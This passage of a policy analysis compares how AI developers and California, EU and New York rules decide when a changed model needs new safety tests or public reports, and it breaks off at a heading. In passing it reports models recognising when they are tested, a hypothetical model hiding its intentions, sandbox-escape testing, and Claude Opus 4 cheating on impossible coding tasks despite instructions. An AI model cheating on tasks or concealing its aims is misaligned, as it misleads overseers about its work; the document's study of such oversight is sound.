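In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The trigger is the developer's plan to continue a run, so nobody has to decide whether the new model is significantly better than an old one, though staff still need to decide which runs count as "frontier".

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks progress. After analysing whether it is safe to do so, they should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes, then fix any weaknesses they find. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By contrast, Google's safety-case rule covers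 external and high-risk internal deployments but not further development.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and to deploy, where development includes training and fine-tuning. Its definition of deployment includes applying a system to real-world tasks, and it notes that safety cases can inform decisions about internal deployment.

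*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in terms of a system's deployment in a given context. Under this definition, a case for letting a model answer employees' questions would not justify letting it manage the company's servers. The developer would need a new argument for the new use, even if the model hadn't changed.

Safety cases are harder to make during training because the model keeps changing. In the first week of a run, staff might correctly argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to escape its sandbox. By the sixth week, that may no longer be true. The developer then has to decide how much the model can improve before it needs a new safety case, which is the same problem that evaluation triggers were meant to solve. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them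 as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI extended its reviews to internal use in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). The document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, models train and work in sandboxes, and frontier training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

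Reviewing a model at each stage is simpler than the 2025 rule on internal agents. Staff must review a model before colleagues use it for practical work, even if it barely improves on the last one. This works less well for updates within a stage, because a much stronger checkpoint that replaces an internal model may need testing even though it hasn't moved to a new stage. OpenAI also doesn't fully specify who makes the decision, since its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

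The industry-wide capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November could apply even earlier, because staff can measure perplexity on a checkpoint during pretraining. A company might therefore have to demonstrate its safeguards before anyone had used the model for work. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

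## What developers promise to publish when an evaluation is triggered

People outside a company usually learn about its dangerous-capability tests only from what the company publishes. Frameworks link testing and publication in three ways:

- The developer publishes a model card or system card with every significant release, whether or not the release triggered new tests.
- A trigger leads to tests, staff write an internal report on the results, and the company publishes a summary.
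- The trigger is itself a duty to publish, so a model that meets some condition must have a public analysis.

Publishing a card with every significant release, rather than only when an evaluation is triggered, matters most when a release triggers nothing. Without that card, the public may get no document and won't know why.

### Model cards and Capability Reports

In 2023, Anthropic promised model cards for "significant new models", describing their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. It also promised to publish evaluation results after deployment "where possible". Some results would appear in the first model card, and others later if a delay served "a broad safety interest". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would get the results promptly. The promise to publish results was separate from the one about model cards, so it could also have covered routine three-monthly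 evaluations of older models.

From October 2024, Anthropic staff wrote a Capability Report at the end of each comprehensive assessment, including a recommendation on deployment. The company promised to publish a summary of "related" reports whenever it deployed a model, and it retained its promise to publish model cards for significant new models. Most employees would also see a summary, while a smaller group would get a nearly complete version and could point out technical problems.

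Anthropic would publish the summary only if it released the model publicly. If it kept a model for further training or limited use, it expected to share the evaluation details with a US government body instead. Anthropic could therefore run the full tests on a model and use it internally for months without publishing any results.

The policy also did not require a report when a preliminary assessment found too little change to justify full tests. The public would get no summary of the decision not to run them, and the board and the Trust might not hear of it either.

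During this period, Anthropic planned to publish its approach to future assessments, with updates at least every 6 to 12 months. Where possible, it would describe the results that would show a model was no longer safe to store under its existing safeguards. This promise was more useful than the summaries because it would have let readers compare a new model's results with a standard Anthropic had set beforehand. The current policy contains no such promise.

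### Risk Reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover every public model, including those that met no trigger, and Anthropic says explicitly that they will not accompany each new model. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must also publish a separate analysis.

For each model a Risk Report covers, Anthropic must describe the evaluations, the safeguards and how well the safeguards work. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report.

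In July 2026, Anthropic began giving each report a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. It wants the reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to remain useful for several months. The gap is reasonable for that purpose, but a report published on 1 September may describe the models and safeguards as they were on 2 August. Anthropic may add later information but does not guarantee that this information will be complete.

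The coverage date also creates a gap for short-lived models. If Anthropic released a model after one coverage date and withdrew it before the next, no Risk Report would have to cover it. This is most likely with an experimental preview that the company soon replaces.

System cards could fill that gap, but Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require one for a significant new model. It mentions them only in passing, as documents that come with new models, whereas versions 1.0 and 2.2 both committed Anthropic to publishing model cards. Anthropic still publishes system cards and deals with its legal obligations in separate documents, so the commitment may have moved elsewhere.

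Anthropic can remove material from the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, prevent harm or protect someone's privacy. Since July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so they can object if Anthropic removes too much from the public version.

An outside review is automatically compulsory only when a report on a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research is redacted so heavily that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The reviewers then publish their own comments, including on whether the redactions were justified. For a heavily redacted report on less capable models, a review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one.

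### OpenAI's "major deployments"

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish information about its results for "major deployments", including what staff tested, the capability evaluations for each tracked risk, the reasons for its decision to deploy, and anything else that was decisive. If a model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe its safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

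This promise comes closest to a commitment to publish a document for every significant release. It applies whether or not the automated tests found warning signs or experts studied the model further, so the public should also see reassuring results. The published reasons for deployment are valuable because the same test score can support different decisions.

OpenAI said when announcing the framework that it would give clearer guidance on how the company discloses its work. The framework is fairly clear about what OpenAI will publish, but much less clear about when. It doesn't define "major" or set a deadline, so publishing a document two months after the release would not clearly break the promise.

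The deployments that OpenAI must test also differ from "major deployments". Suppose staff distil a small model from a larger one and find that it is unexpectedly good at biology. The framework requires automated tests and a report to the Safety Advisory Group. But if OpenAI regards the launch of a small, cheap model as minor, it has not promised to tell the public anything. The same could happen with an agent that only OpenAI's staff use.

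OpenAI sometimes publishes more than it has promised. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a day after reaching that conclusion. Astra was still unreleased, so the promise about major deployments did not clearly apply. OpenAI said it shared the news because transparency with the public and with safety and security experts was important. This was a good decision, and it shows that a developer can publish a finding quickly. But outsiders can't infer that OpenAI would announce the next such finding, or that silence about another unreleased model means staff have found nothing.

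A promise tied to deployments will also cover less of OpenAI's safety work if the company carries out its newer plans. OpenAI has proposed safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs, which staff would write long before a release, and some of those models might never reach the public. OpenAI could use the framework it is preparing for these practices to say which of the documents it will publish.

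### What Google promises to disclose

The main disclosure promise in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is to governments. If Google finds that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. The information may include test results, details of the model and plans for reducing the risk. Google may also consider telling other outside organisations.

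The clause should rarely apply to a new release. Google's framework allows a release only if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, and an unmitigated risk to public safety would be hard to judge acceptable. The clause is more relevant to an unreleased model, or to a public one whose safeguards have failed. Under the clause, Google would not tell the authorities about a model that had reached a critical level but had safeguards the company considered adequate.

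Google publishes model cards and safety reports, including for its Gemini models, but the disclosure section doesn't require them. In July 2023, however, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new public models. Anthropic noted that year that its deployment measures, which included model cards, overlapped substantially with those promises. Like Anthropic's policy, the White House commitments left companies to decide which new models were significant. Google now has legal duties in addition to these voluntary commitments.

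Google's commitment to publish is separate from its rule on testing. Google could decide that an updated model had not changed materially, skip the full assessment and publish a model card with general benchmark scores. Version 3.1 doesn't require the card to mention that decision, so the public may not learn of it. Meta's 2026 framework links testing and publication more explicitly, because certain changes require a new public report with evaluation results.

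### What the public would see of a minor update

Suppose a company finishes a full round of tests on version 4.0 of its model on 1 March. On 10 April it releases version 4.1, fine-tuned to work better with spreadsheets. General benchmark scores rise by one point, effective compute hardly changes, and staff see no sign of a new dangerous skill. The update triggers no full tests under any of these frameworks.

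| Framework | Why the update triggers nothing | What the framework promises the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Growth is below 4x and three months have not passed | A model card, if 4.1 is a "significant new model"; results of the next regular round, where possible |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The model is not "notably more capable" | A model card on the same condition; perhaps a summary of the report on 4.0 |
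| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model is not "significantly more capable" | Evaluation results in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The update has no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold | Nothing, unless the release is a "major deployment" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The update is not materially more capable | Nothing |
| Meta, 2026 | The change is not material, so Meta presumes the same level of risk | No new report |

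If Anthropic had published its last Risk Report on 1 March, the next would be due between 1 June and 1 September, so readers would wait between seven weeks and almost five months for results on version 4.1. The report might discuss 4.0 and 4.1 only jointly, because Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. But the company must justify any such grouping, and that justification would come close to explaining why the update didn't need its own analysis.

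Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to publish more about a minor update than any of the other developers, even though the policy sets no schedule for running the tests.

The promise about "related" reports in version 2.2 is harder to interpret. If staff relied on the Capability Report for model version 4.0 when they released 4.1, that report is arguably related to the new release, and Anthropic should have published a summary of it. The summary would have shown readers which tests the company was relying on. On a narrower reading, the promise covers only reports on the model that Anthropic is deploying, so there would have been nothing to summarise.

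### Whether to publish a decision not to test

A developer could publish a short notice whenever it releases a model without new dangerous-capability tests, but none of the frameworks in the table clearly requires one at release. Without a notice, outsiders can't tell whether the developer carefully decided against new tests or overlooked them. For example, if a company releases eight updates in a year and publishes one new assessment, staff may have made sound comparisons for the other seven or none at all.

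Notices would also help readers track small gains that add up. If six notices in a row each reported that effective compute had grown 1.3x since the previous version, a reader could calculate that it had grown about 4.8x in total (1.3⁶). Under a 4x rule, the reader could then ask why the company had not tested the sixth version.

The number of updates developers release is a good reason not to write a full analysis of each one, but a much weaker reason not to state, in two or three sentences, that a new model belongs to a category the company has already analysed. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry similarly suggest that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release doesn't need its own. A notice for every small fix would still take up staff time, and people would soon be copying the same paragraph from one release to the next, so a company could collect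 the notices for minor updates and publish them once a month.

A company might not want to reveal sensitive evidence, such as how much compute an update used or that the update came close to the company's alarm level on a weapons test. It could publish its decision without the score. Anthropic now does something similar when it discloses that it has removed something from a Risk Report without revealing what.

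More seriously, a notice could reassure people without good reason. Many readers would take "no significant change in capability" to mean that staff had tested the update for dangerous skills, when they might only have looked at general benchmarks. A vague notice could be worse than silence. Companies that fear criticism or legal trouble might prefer vague wording, because a precise claim is easier to prove wrong.

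On balance, developers should publish these notices for every new version of their most capable models, as long as each notice is specific. Each should include the reference model, the comparison and the date of the last full tests, and identify who made the decision. If staff ran no dangerous-capability tests on the update, the notice should state that. Staff need most of these facts to make the decision properly, so publishing them should take little extra work.

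OpenAI has set a precedent for promising to publish a decision. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change. Skipping full tests is usually less serious than weakening safeguards, but developers do it far more often. If a supposedly minor update later turned out to be dangerous, a public notice of the decision to skip full tests would give investigators a dated record of what staff had checked before the release.

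## How California, New York and EU rules define a reportable model change

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a report when they release certain new or changed models. For their largest models, Anthropic and Google DeepMind must now publish a system card or something equivalent, which their own frameworks don't require.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. It doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or when to repeat them, and it lets each large developer decide which changes are big enough to report.

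### How California counts training compute

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it in March, then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning for a version it releases in October. Only the October version, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, is a frontier model. The developer should therefore publish a report on it, even if it is only slightly better than the March version.

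SB 53 counts compute used after pretraining, which Anthropic's later definition of effective compute left out. But SB 53 counts raw compute, so it misses gains from more efficient methods. It also doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model from which a developer distils a smaller one.

The law usually won't cover a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model either. If a startup uses 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train, the model's total compute is above the 10²⁶ limit. But the law applies only to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model, and the startup has used 1% of the limit.

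From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. Raw compute is easier for outsiders to check than effective compute, because they can estimate it without a developer's private test results, though perhaps only roughly.

### What counts as "substantially modified"

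A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report includes the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses.

Developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year count as large, and must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough.

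The statute defines "frontier model" and "deploy" but not "substantially modified". It instead requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A smaller frontier developer must publish the basic report for a substantially modified model but does not have to explain how it decides that a model has been substantially modified.

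Like the companies' triggers, this rule compares a changed model with an earlier one, but it doesn't specify which. A developer can specify this in its criterion. The last version with a report is a better choice than the previous update, because the comparison then includes all the small changes made since that report.

The rule also depends on how much a model has changed, not on whether it has become more dangerous. A developer that retrained a model to remove most of its virology knowledge might have to report the result as a substantial modification, even though the new version is safer. This is reasonable for a disclosure law, because customers and researchers would want to know that the old test results no longer describe the model.

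The statute is less clear about whether new tools and scaffolding count as substantial modifications. Its rule on counting compute groups "material modifications" with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which alter the model's weights. That suggests lawmakers meant changes to the model itself. A developer could still count a major new tool as a substantial modification, and should if the tool lets customers do dangerous things they couldn't do before.

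A large developer has a legal duty to follow the criterion it has written down. The statute, in AGORA's copy, also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and the law creates civil penalties. This makes the criterion stronger than a voluntary promise, but it also gives companies a reason to keep it vague. A company could easily break a rule that specified "any gain of five points on our biology tests", and a violation would be much harder to prove if the rule said "a material change in capability" instead.

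SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google added a condition for repeating a full assessment but didn't mention it in the changelog. A company that made a similar change to a framework covered by SB 53 would arguably have to explain it.

### The criteria that developers published

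On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says the policy may go beyond the law or differ from it.

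Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework outlines the risk categories, capability tiers and security measures, but gives no test for a substantial modification. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe that test in the framework itself, and the law obliges Anthropic to follow what it describes there. The phrase "significantly more capable" in Anthropic's voluntary policy may set a different standard.

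Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework lets Anthropic experiment with the policy without making every promise in it a legal duty. But a breach of the policy would not necessarily be a breach of the framework. SB 53 still offers some protection, because it also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

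OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53, but the phrase "substantially modified" doesn't appear in it. The closest substitute is OpenAI's promise to update its report after a material change, but that promise applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI treats the EU's model report and California's transparency report as one document, so in practice the same rule may determine when a change is reportable in both places. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that the rule covers both.

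Version 3.1 of Google's framework has a more detailed test for changed models, but staff use it to decide whether to repeat a full risk assessment, not whether to publish a report. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that the company complies with SB 53, but that statement doesn't give readers a criterion they can apply to the next version of Grok.

Meta's 2026 framework comes closest to what the law calls for, because it lists the kinds of change that lead to a new public report. The list relies on words such as "substantially" and "materially", but it makes clear that new tools and scaffolding can count as such changes.

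Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Without a threshold, readers can't tell how large a change must be to count, so it helps to know who decided that an update was too small to report.

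### When the EU Code calls for new tests

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. Developers can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to meet those duties. The code's safety and security chapter covers testing much more directly than SB 53 does.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based mainly on that chapter might look like. METR wrote it in the voice of a hypothetical developer, so it is easy to mistake for a company's policy. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply with the Code and does not present it as a recommendation. The draft is a useful guide to how the Code's rules fit together, but its details don't bind any company.

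The draft has the developer start assessing risk when pretraining begins. It then calls for lighter tests, which can be automated, at several trigger points:

- each doubling of effective compute
- the end of each phase of post-training
- before new teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities
- before the model runs significant operations inside the company
- when benchmarks show new capabilities

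OpenAI also chose doubling as its interval in 2023, and it appears to be METR's choice. The draft leaves a blank where a real developer would justify its own trigger points. Together, these triggers would catch most of the changes that a compute rule misses, including reinforcement learning and better tools.

A developer that adopted METR's list would be promising considerably more than OpenAI does with the optional light tests in its governance framework.

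The developer does a full assessment before putting the model on the market. It does another whenever there are, or will be, material changes to the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), its configuration, its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do), or the reasons for accepting its risks. Because a planned change counts, staff should assess a new version before customers get it.

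METR's draft is broader than Google's test, which requires both a material gain in capability and a weakened justification, whereas either would be enough under the draft. For example, a model that had learned to hide its intentions but scored the same on every benchmark would need a full assessment under METR's draft because its propensities had changed, but it might not need one under Google's test.

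### Updating the report to the AI Office

A developer documents its assessment in a model report and sends it to the EU's AI Office. In METR's draft, the developer also repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed since the last report or update, if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

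OpenAI's version of the six-month rule has the same three exceptions but promises less. Every six months, OpenAI determines whether to update the report, where METR's developer repeats the assessment. The wording about unchanged models is also looser:

| | METR's draft | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same | Capabilities, propensities and affordances | Capabilities |
| How much change ends the exception | Any | Material change |

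If OpenAI connected an older model to software that let it operate a customer's computer, the model's affordances would change even if its capabilities did not. The exception for unchanged models would then no longer apply under METR's wording. It might still apply under OpenAI's wording, although OpenAI separately promises an update if the way it integrates a model materially increases risk.

OpenAI also promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is good practice because it gives staff something definite to check when they update the model. For example, if the justification depends on the model failing at a particular laboratory task, a version that succeeds at that task needs a new assessment. Publishing these conditions where safe would also help outsiders, but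 OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise to do that.

### Models similar to ones already assessed

The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models saves developers from repeating work when a model adds little risk. The developer has to justify the exception for each systemic risk it has identified, so a small model that is weaker than its predecessor at cyberattacks but better at biology doesn't qualify. In METR's draft, a qualifying model also doesn't have to go to independent evaluators after release.

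To use the exception properly, a developer has to compare the models on each risk, so it can't rely only on a small change in version number or a short training run. This makes the exception safer than OpenAI's older exemption for distilled and fine-tuned models, which requires no such comparison.

The comparison will be difficult for some risks. The Code covers harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but OpenAI has no risk tiers for manipulation. OpenAI would need other evidence that a new model is no more manipulative than the old one.

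### When a changed model counts as a new one

Under European Commission guidelines that METR quotes, a model's lifecycle begins when its large pretraining run starts. Anything the same company later builds from that run, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

So giving a model a new name or version number doesn't make it a new model. Suppose a developer releases three versions from one pretraining run over two years, each with much more reinforcement learning than the last. The Commission would count all three as one model. The developer would update its existing report for the second and third versions, and would do a full assessment first if the changes were material. Google's rule about foundational training runs is very similar, but it matters more because it also helps decide which models automatically get a full assessment.

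The Commission uses a different test when a company modifies somebody else's model. The company generally takes on the duties of a provider only if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its 2026 framework, and both tests miss dangerous fine-tuning that takes little compute.

California's law does not define a line between new and existing models, but the distinction matters less there because a new model and a substantially modified one need the same report.

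### New York from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to bring it closer to California's SB 53, so large developers will probably have much the same duty in New York to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer could then use one criterion for substantial modification in both states, and if that criterion were weak, New York's law would do little to correct it.

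*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This may help explain why SB 53 lets developers decide how large a change must be to be reportable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already replaced their numerical triggers with judgment by the time the bill passed in September 2025.

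### Where reporting and testing come apart

The laws and the companies' own triggers often give different answers about the same change.

| Change | California's public report | Full assessment under METR's EU draft | A company's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public frontier model learns to interpret video, with no sign of greater danger | Yes, if the developer considers the modification substantial | Yes, if the change in capability is material | Google: no full assessment if its reasons for accepting the risk still hold |
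| A developer builds a much stronger agent for its own staff | No, because staff are not a third party | Lighter tests during development; a full assessment if the change is material | OpenAI: tests if the agent substantially advances the frontier |
| A small distilled model, below 10²⁶ operations, is unexpectedly good at biology | No | Depends on whether the AI Act's duties apply to the model | OpenAI: tests |
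| A developer releases the weights of a model that it previously ran only on its own servers | Unclear, because the model is the same | Yes, if the change in access is material | OpenAI: tests if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |

A change such as the video update can be reportable in California without requiring new tests. A large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but SB 53 doesn't require the framework to call for a new assessment after every substantial modification. If Google decided that its earlier reasons still held, it could publish the report and rely on the old assessment.

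Such a report would still be useful because it would have to describe the assessments behind the release truthfully, so a careful reader could notice that the results came from an earlier version. None of the main voluntary frameworks clearly requires developers to give notice when they decide not to test, and this report would come close to such a notice. But readers get it only if the developer considers the modification substantial, and the decisions that most need explaining concern updates that a developer considers minor.

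Early access for selected customers can also require a report under SB 53 without requiring Google's full assessment. Google may skip that assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. SB 53 doesn't require a report if the people given access mainly help develop or evaluate the model. If they are customers using it for their own work, the release counts as a deployment and requires a report, even if nobody else can use the model.

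The reverse case, in which a change requires tests but no public report, is most serious for internal models. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state may learn about a powerful internal agent months before the public does. But a developer that never assesses the agent may have nothing to send, although its framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use.

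## How the tests were applied to particular releases

Anthropic often states in a model's system card whether the model had changed enough to need full tests. Since early 2026 it has mostly compared new models with its most capable ones, and it summarises those comparisons on a web page called the Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). The table lists Anthropic's decisions alongside two OpenAI releases and one from Google DeepMind.

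| Release | Compared with | What the developer concluded | Tests it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Effective compute grew less than 4x | Weapons, hacking and autonomy, plus outside testers |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | Not stated | No full tests needed | The same areas, plus outside testers for the new Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Below both the 4x and six-month conditions | Automated tests only |
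| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Earlier Claude models | Full tests needed | Automated tests, trials with people, outside testers |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Sabotage risk report due | A sabotage risk assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No advance on the best model | Weapons, AI research and misalignment |
| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Less capable | The same areas |
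| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not more capable overall | The same areas |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | More capable | The same areas, plus METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Equal or better on many tests | The same areas, plus METR |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not more capable | The same areas |
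| Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | Anthropic's most advanced models | Less capable | The same areas, with only automated weapons tests |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI's frontier models | Not a frontier model | Accuracy, refusals and jailbreaks, published in May |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | GPT-5 | An addendum instead of a full card | Disallowed content, mental health and emotional reliance, among others |
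| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judged against the stronger, fully tested model | Extra cyberattack tests |

Anthropic tested all nine Claude models in the table that it judged to be below its trigger or no more capable than its best model. Its policy didn't require tests for the first four, and it has set no testing schedule since. Testing all nine is a good record, but the sample is biased because it would leave out any update that Anthropic released without a system card.

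Anthropic published far fewer numbers about the size of the change. It gave no effective compute figure for any of the four models it judged under the 4x rule. In its summaries of the five later models, it gave an overall score only for Sonnet 5.5.

### Two updates that stayed below 4x

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* contains the earliest decision in the table. Anthropic called the model an improvement on Claude 3 Opus but found that it "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold". Four months later, in its *Model Card Addendum* for an upgraded Sonnet and a new Haiku, Anthropic decided that neither model had triggered the full tests.

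Over the same period, Claude models got much better at programming. In Anthropic's internal test, a model must fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source project, and its code must pass tests it can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of similar tasks.

| Model | Internal coding test | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21% | Not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 22.2% |
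| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 64% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | 74% | 40.6% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 78% | 49.0% |

The first update raised the internal score by 26 percentage points, more than the 17-point gap between Claude 3 Sonnet and the more capable Claude 3 Opus. The skill tested was also relevant to risk, since Anthropic used similar coding tasks as an early sign of autonomy. These facts are a reason to want a figure for the growth in effective compute, but they don't prove that it grew by 4x, because fine-tuning on one kind of task can raise one score a great deal.

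Anthropic also reported gains in other dangerous areas, and called them "consistent with the incremental training and elicitation techniques applied to this model". That explanation doesn't settle whether the changes were large enough to trigger new evaluation, because the 2023 policy, which applied at the time, counted better fine-tuning towards effective compute. Anthropic may have measured only pretraining, as its next policy specified, but it didn't explain its method.

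The October ruling is even harder to assess, because Anthropic didn't name the reference model. If it used Claude 3 Opus, total growth over both updates had to stay below 4x while the coding score doubled. If it used a model it had fully tested more recently, only growth since that model counted.

Anthropic still tested the June model extensively. It measured the model's knowledge useful for weapons, checked how much it helped non-experts, and gave it hacking and coding challenges. Anthropic also set "thresholds of concern" beforehand. If the model had crossed one, Anthropic planned to convene its Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of its evaluations and outside experts to decide whether the model needed more tests or stronger protection. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version, and METR did an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. Anthropic linked this work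 to its voluntary promises to governments to test before any major release, and those promises seem to have mattered more than the trigger.

The October Sonnet also gained the ability to operate a computer by reading the screen and moving the cursor. A compute multiple is a poor measure of a change like that. Anthropic checked whether the ability changed how a model could cause a catastrophe, and concluded that it didn't yet. For example, a model that controls the mouse might let a novice run hacking tools, but Anthropic thought that anyone who depended on such help would lack the knowledge to be an extreme threat.

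In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman also disputed the baseline. He objected that Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus had described a level as only a warning line, when the policy had made it the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. An Anthropic employee replied that this was "just a difference in terminology". But the difference matters if a model lands between the two, because passing a warning line leads to a closer look, while passing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards.

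### Opus 4.1 and the value of optional tests

In its *System Card Addendum* (2025), Anthropic applied both parts of its "notably more capable" standard to Claude Opus 4.1 and found that the model met neither relative to Opus 4. The six-month part is easy to check, because Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August. For the 4x part, Anthropic again gave no multiple, but it published many test scores, some of which are below.

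| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | No formal threshold |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 | Not given |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 2.99x | 2.84x | 4x |
| A text-based reinforcement learning task | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |

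These results support the ruling. The difference in biology scores is far smaller than the 0.09 margin of error, and most of the AI research scores fell. Anthropic attributed the lower scores to ordinary fluctuation, which is plausible for two such similar models. But nobody outside the company knows whether a 4x gain would raise scores on these tests by five points, twenty points, or some other amount.

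Anthropic limited its testing. It ran no trials with people and did not survey its own staff. It also brought in no government testers, relying instead on the outside assessments of Opus 4, which it argued were still relevant to such a similar model. It gave low priority to tests on which its models already scored near the maximum.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, concluded that the tests and the whole system card had been optional. He was right about the policy, but while preparing the comparison, Anthropic found mistakes in what it had published about Opus 4. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Opus 4 had cheated 19% of the time when told not to, rather than the published 5%. Anthropic had also misreported two of the five scores on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

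As far as anyone can tell, neither mistake affected the ruling on Opus 4.1. But a developer that exempts an update from testing relies on the reference model's results, and if it never rechecks them, it carries any mistakes forward to the next model.

### Opus 4.5 and the promise of sabotage reports

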